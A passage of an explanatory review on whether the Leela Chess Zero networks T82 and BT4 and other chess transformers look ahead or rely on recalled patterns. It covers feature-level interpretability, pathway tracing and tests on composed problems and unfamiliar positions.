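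The informal trial that Jenner described to Filan avoids this problem with probabilities because it measured T82's evaluation of the whole position. That evaluation fell only when the researchers disrupted both winning lines. Jenner compares this to a logical "or" or to taking a maximum, which is how a search would treat two winning moves. However, a network that evaluates a position as won whenever it detects any winning motif would behave the same way.

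### Mates and rejected lines

In a separate analysis, Cruz examined positions with two competing mates. Lichess had no puzzles of the 112 type in which T82's top two first moves both forced mate in two, so Cruz composed a few positions. T82 sometimes chose neither mate. In these positions, L12H12 linked the squares of the third and first moves, both within each line and between the two lines. The links between lines could reflect a joint evaluation of the two, but the positions are too few and too unusual to establish this.

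Cruz also found ten puzzles in which the first two moves are the same but two different third moves give mate. In the one where L12H12 responded most strongly, both mating squares supported the first move. A search would gain nothing from a second mate, since one is enough to win. This looks more like adding up evidence for a move than searching, although it is a single example and L12H12 contributed little.

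T82 can also represent a line that it does not play. L12H12 mainly connects the squares of the listed solution, even in puzzles where T82 ranks another move first. In puzzles where T82 ranks the solution first in a middle layer but not in its final output, Sandmann and colleagues could still identify the solution's third move with up to 79% accuracy, compared with 90% in puzzles that T82 solves. This doesn't show that T82 evaluated several lines from the start, because the information about the third move could be left over from when the solution ranked first.

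### General mechanism or specialised patterns

The network uses L12H12 at different distances, which is further evidence that it doesn't store a separate rule for each combination. But L12H12 may not track the order of the moves. It might only connect a square where the player gives up a piece with another where the player can strike, which would be useful both for following a line and for recognising a motif.

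The differences between puzzle types suggest that the look-ahead is specialised. A general procedure for following a line should not need different heads for mates and other wins, or fail to track a future move because it is a recapture. However, a general procedure could use specialised parts, just as T82 has separate heads for knight, bishop and rook movement.

Cruz acknowledges that the experiments cannot definitively distinguish true planning from sophisticated pattern matching. He suggests testing whether these abilities carry over to positions that were not in the training data or to chess with slightly different rules, where stored patterns should be less useful.

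## Tracing a move choice through the whole chess network

The experiments on T82 began with a guess about where the network might store future moves. Lin and colleagues instead first broke the computation of BT4, a larger Lc0 network, into small parts and measured which parts affect a given move. They then tried to work out what those parts represent. This approach could reveal steps that nobody had thought to test. BT4 has 15 layers, like T82, but represents each square with 1,024 numbers and has 32 attention heads per layer.

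### From activations to features

A single activation in a network like this rarely has one clear meaning. Networks appear to represent more concepts than they have activations by giving each concept its own pattern across many activations, with the patterns overlapping. A sparse autoencoder is a small model meant to separate these patterns. It learns a long list of patterns, called features, whose meanings nobody specifies in advance, and rebuilds the activations from only a few of them at a time.

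*Contrastive Sparse Autoencoders for Interpreting Planning of Chess-Playing Agents* (Poupart, 2024) used this method to look for plans in a convolutional Lc0 network. Each example joined the activations for a starting position to those for a later position from either a good line or a worse one. Training pushed one group of features to be the same for both lines and another to differ, so that the second group would capture what distinguished the good line.

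The results were weak. A probe that used all the features to tell good lines from worse ones reached an F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 0.578, compared with about 0.5 for guessing on equal numbers of each. The features meant to differ scored 0.566 on their own, and those meant to stay the same scored 0.537. Poupart hand-picked the two illustrated features, one linked to piece safety and one to rook threats. The network's input included the later positions, as it did for the concepts that Schut and colleagues found, so the features can't show that the network looks ahead.

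A sparse autoencoder describes the activations at one point in the network. A transcoder imitates what a part of the network does to them. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, used transcoders to trace computations in language models. After its attention part, each layer of BT4 has a feed-forward part, which processes each square separately. The transcoder receives the same numbers x as the feed-forward part and computes

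z = the 30 largest entries of Wx + b, with all others set to zero

output ≈ Vz + c

Here z has 16,384 entries, one for each feature, and training determines W, b, V and c. Each column of V is the pattern that one feature, when active, adds to the square. The transcoder thus turns the feed-forward part's output for a square into a sum of 30 contributions and a constant.

Attention heads need similar treatment because they also mix several jobs. He, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding the Nature of Attention with Low-Rank Sparse Decomposition*, give the example of language-model heads that turn "Monday" into "Tuesday" but also handle acronyms. Conversely, one job may be spread over several heads. Their replacement, called Lorsa, consists of thousands of very small heads, each of which can pass on only a single number. The activation of one such head on square i is

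z(i) = Σ A(i, j) · (w · x(j))

where the sum runs over all 64 squares j, A(i, j) is the attention weight from j to i, and w selects one piece of information from square j. Each term gives the contribution of one square, so researchers can trace a feature active on h7 back to, say, a bishop on d3. Lin and colleagues gave each attention part of BT4 16,384 of these heads, with 30 active on each square, and treated them as features too.

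### Checking features against rules

To interpret a feature, Lin and colleagues looked at the squares where it was most active. For some features, they then wrote a rule and tested it by its precision and recall. Precision is the share of the feature's active squares that satisfy the rule, and recall is the share of squares satisfying the rule where the feature is active. The table gives six examples, with layers counted from zero.

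| What the feature appears to mark | Layer and part | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| An opponent's knight | 0, feed-forward | 100% | 100% |
| A square an opponent's rook defends along its row | 0, attention | 99.3% | 23.8% |
| A square the player's bishop can reach | 7, attention | 86.3% | 65.8% |
| A square where the opponent's queen threatens mate in one | 1, feed-forward | 67.0% | 10.0% |
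| A square where the player's queen or rook gives mate | 13, feed-forward | 64.5% | 75.2% |
| The target square of the move the network prefers | 14, feed-forward | 99.2% | 78.7% |

The simplest features fit their rules perfectly, while the tactical ones fit much less well. Lin and colleagues attribute low recall to rules that are too broad, since BT4 may use separate features for different kinds of mate threat. They also point out that their test counts weak activations on irrelevant squares as errors. Even so, a third of the squares where the mate-threat feature is active contain no such threat. The rule for the feature in layer 13 tests only whether a queen or rook could give check on the square, so its precision is weak evidence that the feature detects mate threats.

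The published list contains 21 features out of about 490,000. In a broader test, three chess players scored, from 1 to 5, how consistently each feature responded to the same thing. Transcoder features averaged 4.15, attention features 3.73 and BT4's own neurons 2.05, so the decomposition produces parts that are easier to interpret. Monroe and colleagues trained a transcoder on a related network that predicts human moves. They also found many features for tactical motifs, such as forks and pins, but they call these results preliminary.

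### Building a pathway

About 57,600 features are active in any position (30 on each of 64 squares, in 30 parts of the network). To find those that matter for a move, Lin and colleagues subtract one feature's contribution at a time from BT4's activations, run the rest of the network normally, and record how much the move's probability changes. For the case below, they keep the 200 features with the largest effects.

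The researchers then look for connections between these features. For each pair in different layers, they remove the earlier feature and measure the change in the later one. If the later feature falls from 4 to 1, the effect is 75%. They discard effects of 10% or less and call the remaining network of features and connections a "reasoning pathway". Each connection in a pathway is therefore a causal effect that they tested on the original network. The features' labels are less certain because they depend on correct interpretation.

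### A missed mate in one

In the main example, White's queen on h3 can take the pawn on h7 with checkmate. White's bishop on d3 protects the queen there, and Black's own knight on g7 blocks the rook on f7 from defending h7. BT4 gives the mating move a probability of only 28.8%, compared with 35.8% for taking the knight with a pawn and 26.1% for a queen capture on d7. Overall, BT4 misses fewer than 1% of mates in one.

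Three attention features, in layers 1, 7 and 8, carry the bishop's support from d3 to h7. When Lin and colleagues cut this connection in all three, the probability of the mate fell only from 28.75% to 23.35%, a log odds reduction of 0.28. When they subtracted the features at twice their actual strength, it fell to 0.7%. They suggest that many layers carry similar information, so subtracting a few features at double strength has an effect similar to removing all the copies. The three features do add very similar patterns to the network. But subtracting a feature twice leaves the reverse of the original signal, which BT4 may never encounter in normal play, so the smaller effect is the more reliable measure of what these three features contribute.

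The evidence about the rook is more convincing. A feature in layer 0 marks squares that an enemy rook defends along its row, and here it is active on g7 but not on h7. Lin and colleagues copied its activation to h7, as if the rook defended the pawn there too. The probability of the mate fell to 9.32%. Several later features for a queen attack on h7 disappeared, and the layer 13 feature for a mating square fell by 31.5%. These changes in BT4 are much what a chess player would expect if the rook defended h7.

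An intervention can mislead even when its result looks sensible. *Linear Pin Representations and the Limits of Patching Evidence* studies the 270-million-parameter transformer of Ruoss and colleagues, using a direction in its activations that represents pinned pieces, which cannot move without exposing their king. Changing the activations along this direction altered the network's evaluation. But a nearly unrelated direction, which represents kings in line with a long-range enemy piece, had a larger effect at the same strength, and the recommended move rarely changed. A useful control in the h7 case would be to copy an unrelated feature of equal strength to h7.

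### The pawn on g2

The explanation for BT4's mistake centres on White's pawn on g2, which protects the queen on h3. The pawn has no part in the mate, but when Lin and colleagues removed it from the board, the probability of the mate rose to 91.7%. Leaving the pawn in place and removing only the layer 0 feature that detects it raised the probability to 90.6%.

Lin and colleagues trace the effect through two later features. One is active on h3 when the queens can be exchanged, and is usually stronger when the player's queen is protected. Its activation falls by 37% without the pawn feature. The other marks possible checks by an enemy rook or queen, and its activation moves from g2 to g7. They conclude that BT4 gives too much weight to defensive connections around its king and queen, and call this "defensive fixation". Sandmann and colleagues describe a similar preference for safe play in T82,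 whose late layers sometimes override a solution that a middle layer has found.

The pawn clearly matters, but the two later features account for little of its effect. Suppressing the queen-exchange feature at double strength raised the probability of the mate by only 3.62 percentage points. Copying the check-threat activation from g2 to g7 lowered the probability of the pawn capture from 35.78% to 32.58%. Both changes are far smaller than the rise of more than 60 points after removing the pawn feature. "Defensive" is also an odd description of the move BT4 prefers, which captures a knight with check.

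BT4 gives each move a score, then converts the scores into probabilities. Removing the pawn feature raised the mate's score by 1.49 and lowered the pawn capture's by 3.05 and the other queen capture's by 4.19. About half of the gain in the mate's log odds came from its own higher score, and almost all of the rest came from the alternatives' lower scores. The pawn feature therefore affects all three moves, and BT4 errs partly by overestimating the other two.

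### Overlap, cohesion and coupling

To see whether candidate moves usually have separate pathways, Lin and colleagues used three measures to compare the two most probable moves in many positions.

Path overlap is the number of features that two moves' pathways share, divided by the number that appear in either, using the 100 most influential features for each move. It averaged 7.05% over randomly chosen positions, so the two moves shared about 13 of their 100 features. Randomly chosen features would overlap by 0.17%. The overlap was 1.63% in "confident" positions, where the two moves' probabilities differed by at least 80 percentage points, and 8.39% in "confused" ones, where they differed by at most 20. It reached 13.7% when both moves started from the same square.

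Path cohesion measures how much removing an earlier feature lowers a later one in the same pathway, on average. Suppose a pathway has three features in successive layers. If removing the first lowers the second by 60% and the third by 40%, and removing the second lowers the third by 80%, the cohesion is 60%. Path coupling is the same average for pairs with one feature from each move's pathway. In confident positions, cohesion was 67.1% and coupling was 1.8%. Cohesion was also higher than coupling in the other groups of positions.

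Lin and colleagues call this parallel reasoning, meaning that BT4 processes its candidate moves at the same time, through largely separate sets of features. This agrees with the two-line experiments on T82.

Some of the separation follows from BT4's policy head. It scores each move from only two squares, so moves between different squares must have largely separate features by the end of the network. Lin and colleagues found that the share of the total effect coming from a move's own two squares approaches 100% by the last layer. Any network with this kind of output would show the same late separation, whether it searched or recognised patterns. The confident positions are also a weak test of how BT4 handles competing candidates, because an 80-point gap between the top two moves leaves the second with a probability of at most 10%.

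### What the replacement layers leave out

The features do not capture everything BT4 computes. In every part of the network, the replacements explain more than 60% of the variation in the output, and the average size of their error is less than 30% of the average size of the output. The attention replacements are least accurate in the middle layers, where the squares of future moves became important in T82.

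Lin and colleagues measured these errors for each part separately. *Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (2026) shows that accurate replacements for individual parts do not guarantee an accurate replacement for the whole network. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers replaced all the feed-forward parts of an 18-layer language model. The resulting model's top prediction matched the original's on only about half of the prompts. The figures for BT4 therefore don't show how often a network built entirely from the replacements would choose the same move as the original.

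This matters less for the h7 experiments, because Lin and colleagues changed features inside the original BT4, where errors in the replacements do not build up from layer to layer. But the pathways still leave out anything the features miss. According to *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026), a transcoder may predict a network's output correctly without using the same internal mechanism, so even accurate features may not match BT4's own steps.

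### Threats, reachable squares and later positions

Lin and colleagues also traced the knight sacrifice on g6. Its pathway includes the h7 pawn's defence of g6 and a group of features on h4 for the rook's later attack. Features in the last layer carry information about this attack from h4 to g6. Jenner and colleagues found the same kind of transfer in T82. Lin and colleagues' result is further evidence of look-ahead, from a different network and a method that does not single out future-move squares in advance. In another position, BT4 moves a knight to stop a mate on h7. A layer 13 feature on h7 marks that the knight could defend that square, and a layer 14 feature carries this information to the square where the knight has to land.

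These features concern future moves, but they may not represent the board on which those moves take place. A rook on h4 attacks the king only once the pawn has left h7. If the features on h4 depend on the pawn leaving, they represent part of a later position. They might instead mark a rook's line towards the king with one piece in the way, which is a fact about the current board. BT4 has at least one feature of this kind. It marks squares from which an enemy rook or queen could give check within two moves, allowing for up to two pieces in between, with 98.3% precision. One test would be to remove the knight, which gives the pawn its reason to leave h7, and see whether the features on h4 stay active.

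None of the 21 features with written rules clearly requires the network to represent a future position. Most concern pieces, captures, or squares that a piece can reach in the current position. A few describe short tactics, such as a check that forces the king aside and wins the rook behind it, but a network can recognise this tactic from how the pieces line up on the current board. The feature for mate threats by the opponent's queen appears in BT4's second layer, after the network has done little computation that could work through moves and replies.

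The best candidate for a longer line is a knight sacrifice on e5, the only move in its position that keeps White's advantage. BT4 gives the move a probability of 42.7%. Lin and colleagues interpret the pathway as including an open file for White's rook, a later queen check on f7, and a possible reply by Black's queen to e7. The reply would be the strongest evidence of look-ahead, but this is one example, and a feature on e7 might only indicate that Black's queen can move there.

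The pathways also contain no clear comparison of outcomes. Two features in the last layer respond when BT4 evaluates the whole position as very good or very bad, but they do not give separate values for the results of different moves. The pawn on g2 affects several candidate moves at once, but only as a fact about the current position.

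## Search or recalled patterns: tests on unfamiliar positions

The squares, attention heads and features found so far influence the choice of move, and many of them concern future moves. Jenner told Filan that such concentrated effects would be hard to explain if T82 did not consider future moves, though other explanations are hard to exclude. One alternative, suggested by p.b., a user of the online forum LessWrong, is that T82 may have learned a very large number of patterns that each span several moves. In positions unlike those in training, a network that recalls patterns should behave differently from one that calculates.

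### What p.b. and Jenner disagree about

p.b. does not dispute the measurements. In the comments on Jenner and colleagues' post, p.b. describes look-ahead as a general algorithm built on two abilities that are fairly easy to learn, predicting moves and evaluating positions. The algorithm plays out the predicted moves and evaluates the positions that follow, so it should also work for combinations that never occurred in training. Patterns improve by becoming more specialised, and the network has to meet many versions of a combination before it learns all the conditions that matter.

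Suppose that no training game ever included a piece that could block the rook's mate on h4 after the knight sacrifice on g6. The network may still have general machinery for bishop moves, and so represent that a black bishop on d2 can reach h6. p.b. argues that a network that relies on recalled patterns would not connect this fact to the sacrifice, and so would still recommend it. A network that looks ahead to the rook's check would detect that the bishop can block it, and would reject the sacrifice.

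Jenner replies that there are many steps between these two cases. A network that has seen one such block on the h-file might fail to generalize to a rook check from h3 instead of h4. It might generalize to the whole h-file but to no other file, to all rook mates, to bishop mates as well, or even to attacks that trap a queen. Jenner sees no point along this range where pattern recognition ends and look-ahead begins. For Jenner, the natural scale runs from a lookup table, which stores an answer for every position, to a brute-force search without rules of thumb, and Lc0 is far from both ends.

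p.b. thinks the scale must have a turning point. A network that stores patterns improves by adding knowledge, while an algorithm makes much of that knowledge unnecessary. If training pushed a network towards search, the network should at some stage discard stored patterns in favour of a general procedure. Small networks do this on some toy tasks, in a process called grokking, but p.b. doubts that it happens in Lc0.

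Jenner also thinks Lc0 falls short of any such turning point, and expects most of its parameters to store knowledge and patterns. He defends the claim that the computation contains one particular structure, in which information about future moves helps determine the present one. Some components, such as the head L12H12, serve many kinds of position, which is the evidence that this structure is somewhat general.

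Part of the disagreement is about what "look-ahead" means. p.b. would play the knight sacrifice instantly in a fast game, after a glance at the conditions, and does not count that as looking ahead. For p.b., calculation means changing the position step by step in the mind, which takes effort and reveals things that experience would not suggest. Jenner and colleagues contrast look-ahead with reliance "purely on collections of simple heuristics", which allows for a network that uses both.

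### Removing a motif from training

p.b. proposes a thought experiment to separate the two. Researchers would train a network to give the best move and also to predict whether the position contains a forced mate. They would remove one tactical motif from the examples for mate prediction, but keep it in the examples for choosing moves. The network would then still learn to play the combination.

If the network looks ahead, it can follow its own moves to the end and recognise the mate there. If it relies on recalled patterns, it should miss nearly all of these mates, because no example in its training connected this motif with mate.

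Jenner expects the network to pass if the motif is very narrow, but is much less sure about a broad one, such as every mate along the king's home row. Even then, Jenner finds a pass plausible if the two outputs are very simple heads on a shared body. The result would therefore depend on how broad a motif the researchers removed and how much computation the two outputs share. In a network like T82, where the outputs share nearly all of it, a pass would not settle whether the network searches or recalls patterns.

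### 1,895 composed problems

In September 2024, p.b. published a test that can be run on an existing network. Lc0's value output estimates the chances of winning, drawing and losing. If the policy picks the first move of a combination because the network has found the mate at the end, the value output should show a high chance of winning. It may not if the policy picks the move because it looks familiar.

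p.b. collected 193,704 problems from the website of Schwalbe, the German association for chess composition. People invent such problems instead of taking them from games, often with the aim of making the solution hard to guess. They are therefore somewhat unlike the positions Lc0 trained on. Many use invented rules, and after p.b. removed these and checked the solutions with Stockfish, 54,424 remained, all with White to move and win.

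In most of the remaining problems, White is so far ahead that many moves win, and the hard part is finding the fastest mate. Lc0 was not trained to win quickly, so p.b. kept only the 1,895 problems with a single winning move, about 3.5% of the checked set. Of these, 1,274 were mates in fewer than ten moves.

The network's preferred first move was correct in just over half of the 1,895 problems. It found the first move more often in longer mates than in shorter ones. Its average estimate of White's winning chances was about 40% in the mates it solved, whatever their length, and about 30% in those it missed. The estimates also followed material. When White was far behind, the average dropped to zero, even in problems where the network had chosen the winning move.

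p.b. compares this with a human solver, who may first judge the position lost and then change that verdict completely on finding the mate. The network's estimates contain no such jump. p.b. infers that the network recognises several tactical motifs that might combine into something, without working out whether they do.

p.b. accepts that the network may mix the two methods, with patterns doing most of the work and look-ahead contributing now and then. Even so, p.b. considers it ruled out that deliberate calculation accounts for a substantial part of Lc0's success at puzzles or at predicting results. Jenner finds it plausible that look-ahead contributes only a small part of Lc0's strength, but objects to "ruled out", because p.b. also tested a narrow set of positions.

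### Lucky first moves

Jenner's main objection is that the problems may be too hard. In many of them, the network may miss the combination entirely and get the first move right only because that move happens to look natural. Low winning estimates would then be expected, and they would be weak evidence about positions where the network does find the combination. Jenner and colleagues had tried to exclude lucky first moves by discarding puzzles that the much weaker Little Demon 2 could solve.

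This objection leads to testable predictions about p.b.'s problems. Little Demon 2 should give the correct first move a fair probability. The larger network should be much less confident than on Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, and often go wrong later in the line even after a correct start. Patching and ablation should have smaller effects. Jenner offered to run these tests if p.b. shared the problems and disagreed with any of the predictions.

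p.b. had considered filtering with a weaker network but expected a different complaint. If the filter keeps only problems that small transformers fail, critics can say that the test merely shows larger transformers failing on a set chosen for being hard for transformers. Both worries are reasonable. A filter like Jenner's selects positions where look-ahead is most likely to appear, and without one the set includes first moves that need no look-ahead at all.

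The averages are consistent with the network having found the mate in some problems and guessed in others. Suppose that, of the problems it got right, it found the mate in 15%, with a winning estimate of 95%, and guessed the rest, with an estimate of 30%. The overall average would be 0.15 × 95% + 0.85 × 30%, or about 40%, which is what p.b. measured. On these invented but plausible figures, the network would have understood about one in seven of the problems it got right. It might also have understood none, because p.b. suspects that these problems differ from the missed ones in other ways, such as material.

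### Why deeper problems can be easier

People and search-based engines usually find longer mates harder, and p.b. expected the same of a network that relied on look-ahead. The network instead did better on longer mates, and p.b. suggests that this is because of how people compose problems. The composer of a mate in two has very few moves in which to create something beautiful, so the first move has to be surprising. In a longer problem the surprise can come later, and the first move can be ordinary.

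An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose a network finds 80% of natural first moves and 40% of surprising ones, without looking ahead. If 30% of the short mates begin with a natural move, it solves 52% of them (0.3 × 80% + 0.7 × 40%). If 70% of the long mates begin with one, it solves 68% of them. p.b. also scored only the first move, so the longer problems gave the network no extra chances to make a mistake.

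The reversal is still some evidence against the view that Lc0 looks ahead reliably over short distances. A mate in two spans only three moves, the distance at which Jenner and colleagues found their clearest effects. But many composed mates in two start with a quiet move that allows many replies, and White needs a different mate against each one. If White has 30 possible first moves and Black has 20 replies to each, White has 600 positions to check for a mate. In Jenner and colleagues' puzzles, the opponent has one obvious reply. A network that follows a single forced line could solve those puzzles and fail on the composed ones, so p.b.'s result is stronger evidence against a broad internal search than against look-ahead along one line.

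There is also some tension in p.b.'s position. In the earlier exchange, p.b. argued that pattern recognition could never find very deep combinations, because almost every one is new. The network's success with deep composed mates fits that argument only if it can find the first move without finding the whole combination, as the flat 40% estimates suggest it can.

### When policy and value disagree

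p.b.'s test assumes that a network which has found a win will express it through both outputs. That is a natural expectation, but training does not enforce it. Grupen, Hanlon and colleagues (2023), in *Policy-Value Alignment and Robustness in Search-based Multi-Agent Learning*, point out that AlphaZero's loss has one term for the policy and another for the value, and none that penalises a contradiction between them.

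Researchers trained AlphaZero-style networks on tic-tac-toe, a four-by-four version of it, and Connect Four. These games have known solutions, so the researchers could compare the value output with the true result. In tic-tac-toe they checked every legal position. The program quickly learned to play perfectly with search, but its value network often gave the wrong result and sometimes predicted a loss with high confidence in a won position. In several of these positions the policy had chosen the winning move. The errors were largest in positions that the program had rarely or never visited during training.

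To measure the disagreement, Grupen and colleagues built a second set of move probabilities from the value network alone. They ran it on the position after each legal move and turned the resulting values v(a) into probabilities:

q(a) = exp(v(a)) / Σ exp(v(b))

The sum is over all legal moves b. They then calculated the Kullback–Leibler divergence of these probabilities from those of the standard policy, which the program derives from its search. They also changed training so that the program sometimes chose its moves with q, and added mirrored or rotated positions where the value estimates were least consistent. These changes reduced the disagreement by up to 76%.

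Lc0 has almost certainly never encountered these composed problems, so its value estimates are likely to be poor on them however the policy finds its moves. This weakens p.b.'s inference but doesn't invalidate it. A forced mate always wins, so if the shared layers had found one, training would strongly reward the value head for using it. Tic-tac-toe is also very different from chess.

The value network does better once the right move has been played. Sandmann and colleagues found that in 97.0% of puzzles where T82 drops a correct solution in its late layers, its value output rates the position after that solution higher than the position after the move T82 chooses. But those estimates come from separate forward passes on later positions, so the network has one less move to calculate.

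### A transformer on boards it never trained on

p.b. could not control what Lc0 had learned from. Mészáros, Reizinger and Huszár (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Tests Reveal Compositionality in Chess Transformers*, trained their own network, a transformer with 16 layers and about 270 million parameters. It learned to predict Stockfish's best move in positions from human games, using the same collection as *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*.

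Before training, the researchers removed about 2.5 million of the 528 million positions because they can arise only after a pawn promotes. In these positions, a player has more pieces of one type than at the start of the game, such as three white queens, or has two bishops on squares of the same colour. The network was therefore never trained on such positions. The researchers also did not prevent it from choosing illegal moves, which programs such as Lc0 exclude automatically.

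They tested it on about 1,000 positions of each kind:

| Positions | Legal moves | Stockfish's first choice | One of Stockfish's top ten |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary puzzles | 100% | 70.5% | 96.9% |
| Ordinary game positions | 100% | 56.3% | 94.2% |
| Puzzles with promoted pieces | 99.6% | 67.7% | 92.9% |
| Game positions with too many pieces of one type | 97.2% | 30.5% | 43.1% |
| Game positions with two bishops on one colour | 97.6% | 30.6% | 50.5% |
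| Chess960 starting positions | 96.5% | 22.7% | 88.8% |
| Other shuffled starting positions | 97.0% | 22.8% | 84.6% |
| Kings with many white knights and rooks | 90.2% | 2.0% | 13.8% |

The rules of movement carried over very well. In the puzzles with promoted pieces, the network's only illegal moves were with pinned pieces, in four of the 342 positions that contained a pin. During training, it learned to move legally on these boards soon after it learned to on ordinary ones. A later version of the study, *Out-of-Distribution Evaluation of Rule-Based and Strategic Reasoning in Chess Transformers*, calls this "robust rule-based reasoning".

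The network's tactics also carried over, at least in puzzles. It solved the whole line in 54.7% of the puzzles with promoted pieces and 58.8% of ordinary ones. This counts against the idea that it stores each combination with the exact set of pieces on the board. But it does not meet p.b.'s challenge, because Mészáros and colleagues removed unusual sets of pieces, not a tactical motif. A fork or a pin works the same way with a third queen elsewhere on the board.

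A general rule also doesn't have to involve looking ahead. Leela Zero checks for stones on a ladder's diagonal, which works for ladder breakers at many distances without following the moves in between.

The drop in the other promoted positions, from 56.3% to about 30%, is harder to interpret. A player with three queens may have many winning moves, and then choosing a different one from Stockfish's isn't a mistake. The starting positions can instead make a player look better than it is, because they allow at most 20 legal moves, and a player choosing at random among 20 would pick one of the top ten half the time.

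In Chess960, the pieces behind the pawns start in a shuffled order, which makes memorised openings useless. The network moved its c-pawn or d-pawn two squares on the first move in 695 of 959 starting positions (72%). Stockfish chose one of these two moves in only 28% of the positions, and varied its choice far more with the arrangement of the pieces. The network seems to have carried over an opening habit and paid little attention to what stood behind the pawns.

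The network did worst on boards where White had two to four rooks and three to 15 knights against a lone king. It could still move the pieces correctly, but its choice was in the top ten only 13.8% of the time, little better than the 12% or so that random choice would achieve on a board with 80 legal moves.

### Whole games, and opponents that search

Mészáros and colleagues also had the network play 500 games in each of three variants against Stockfish at its five lowest skill levels. At these levels Stockfish still searches, but with added noise that makes it play much worse. In standard chess the network scored 61% and came third of six. In Chess960 it scored 36% and came fifth. Its rating fell from about 105 Elo above the average of the same five opponents to about 132 below it, a loss of nearly 240 points.

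In the Chess960 games, Stockfish at full strength played the first ten moves for each side before the network took over, which should have made the positions look more normal. The network still did much worse, while Stockfish searches the same way whatever the starting arrangement.

Horde changes the game more. White has 36 pawns and no king, and Black wins by capturing all of them. The network played against versions of Fairy-Stockfish, a program adapted to chess variants, and came last with a score of 15%. Mészáros and colleagues write that it won 31 of its 250 games as White and 76 of 250 as Black, but their table and the overall score imply that 76 was the total, with 45 wins as Black. They interpret its better results as Black as a sign that it adapted to the new goal. But capturing pieces is usually good in ordinary chess too, so a tendency learned there would explain the small difference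 equally well. About 4% of the moves it chose were illegal. At that rate, it would choose at least one illegal move in about four out of five 40-move games.

Against opponents on Lichess, the network's rating was nearly the same in fast standard chess (1550) and Chess960 (1571). Mészáros and colleagues suggest that people also depend on memorised openings and familiar patterns, so they too play worse in Chess960. The ratings are weak evidence for this because they come from separate groups of players and only 100 games each. The network scored 30% in Chess960 against opponents with an average rating of 2041, which would normally indicate a rating near 1900 rather than 1571, unless the opponents varied widely in strength.

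This network is also much weaker than T82 or BT4, and it learned from Stockfish's choices instead of from visit counts. A stronger network might keep more of its skill in unfamiliar positions.

Lc0 has also been tested on stranger positions, but with its search switched on. In *Disentangling generalization and memorization in large language models using chess*, Pleiss, Schiffer and von Weizsäcker (2026) used 500 well-known opening positions, 500 positions reached by 20 random moves, and 500 with the kings and up to ten other pieces per side placed at random. With two seconds per move, Lc0's average loss per move ranged from about 4 to 54 centipawns (hundredths of a pawn) across the three groups.

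The transformer language models Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Opus 4.6, at their lowest reasoning settings, proposed illegal moves in 51.6% and 72.0% of the scattered positions, respectively. Pleiss and colleagues chose the two-second limit to emphasise the contribution of Lc0's network, but the search could still correct many of the network's errors. Running T82 or BT4 on the same positions without search would show how much of the skill comes from the network.

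### Data and a new task

The amount of training data a network needs should also help distinguish the hypotheses, because an algorithm that works in any position should need fewer examples than a large collection of patterns. *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers* compared networks trained on 10,000, 100,000 and one million games. Puzzle accuracy rose with each increase in data for every size of network. With only 10,000 games, networks of seven million parameters or more began to overfit, meaning they fitted the training positions more closely but did worse on new ones.

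This need for data fits the pattern hypothesis, but a network learning a search algorithm would also need data to learn which moves to consider and how to evaluate the results. A commenter on Jenner's post adds that the layers of an ordinary transformer do not share weights. Even genuine look-ahead might therefore take many examples to learn, as with ladders in Go.

p.b. has proposed another test, which is to fine-tune Lc0 on helpmates. In a helpmate, both sides cooperate to get one of the kings mated. A general method of following moves should transfer quickly to this task, p.b. argues, while knowledge of ordinary combinations should be nearly useless. Jenner expects Lc0 to learn helpmates faster than an untrained network, but mostly because of abilities closer to pattern recognition than to search. It already has machinery for how the pieces move, for example.

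p.b. concedes that the result would be hard to interpret. Failure would be ambiguous too, since Lc0 may look ahead only along lines where the opponent defends well, and a helpmate needs the opposite. One way to sharpen the test would be to fine-tune the network on short helpmates and then try it on longer ones. A method of following moves should extend at least a little further than its training examples, up to the limit set by the number of layers.

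| Test | If the network recalls patterns | If it looks ahead or searches | Result so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar positions | It fails when an important detail never came up in training | It does about as well as in familiar positions that need the same calculation | Mészáros and colleagues' network kept to the rules and solved puzzles with promoted pieces, but lost nearly 240 Elo in Chess960; an Lc0 network found just over half of p.b.'s first moves |
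| Data needs | It needs many examples of every motif | It needs fewer examples once it has learned the procedure | Accuracy rises with more games, which fits both; p.b.'s test of removing a motif remains a proposal |
| Agreement of policy and value | It can choose a winning move while giving a low chance of winning | Its winning estimate jumps when it finds a forced win | p.b. measured about 40% on solved mates and 30% on missed ones, but Grupen and colleagues show that the two outputs can disagree for other reasons |
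| Longer lines | Accuracy depends on how familiar the position and the first move are | Accuracy falls with length, and sharply once a line needs more steps than the network has | On p.b.'s composed problems, the network found the first move of deeper mates more often than that of shorter ones |
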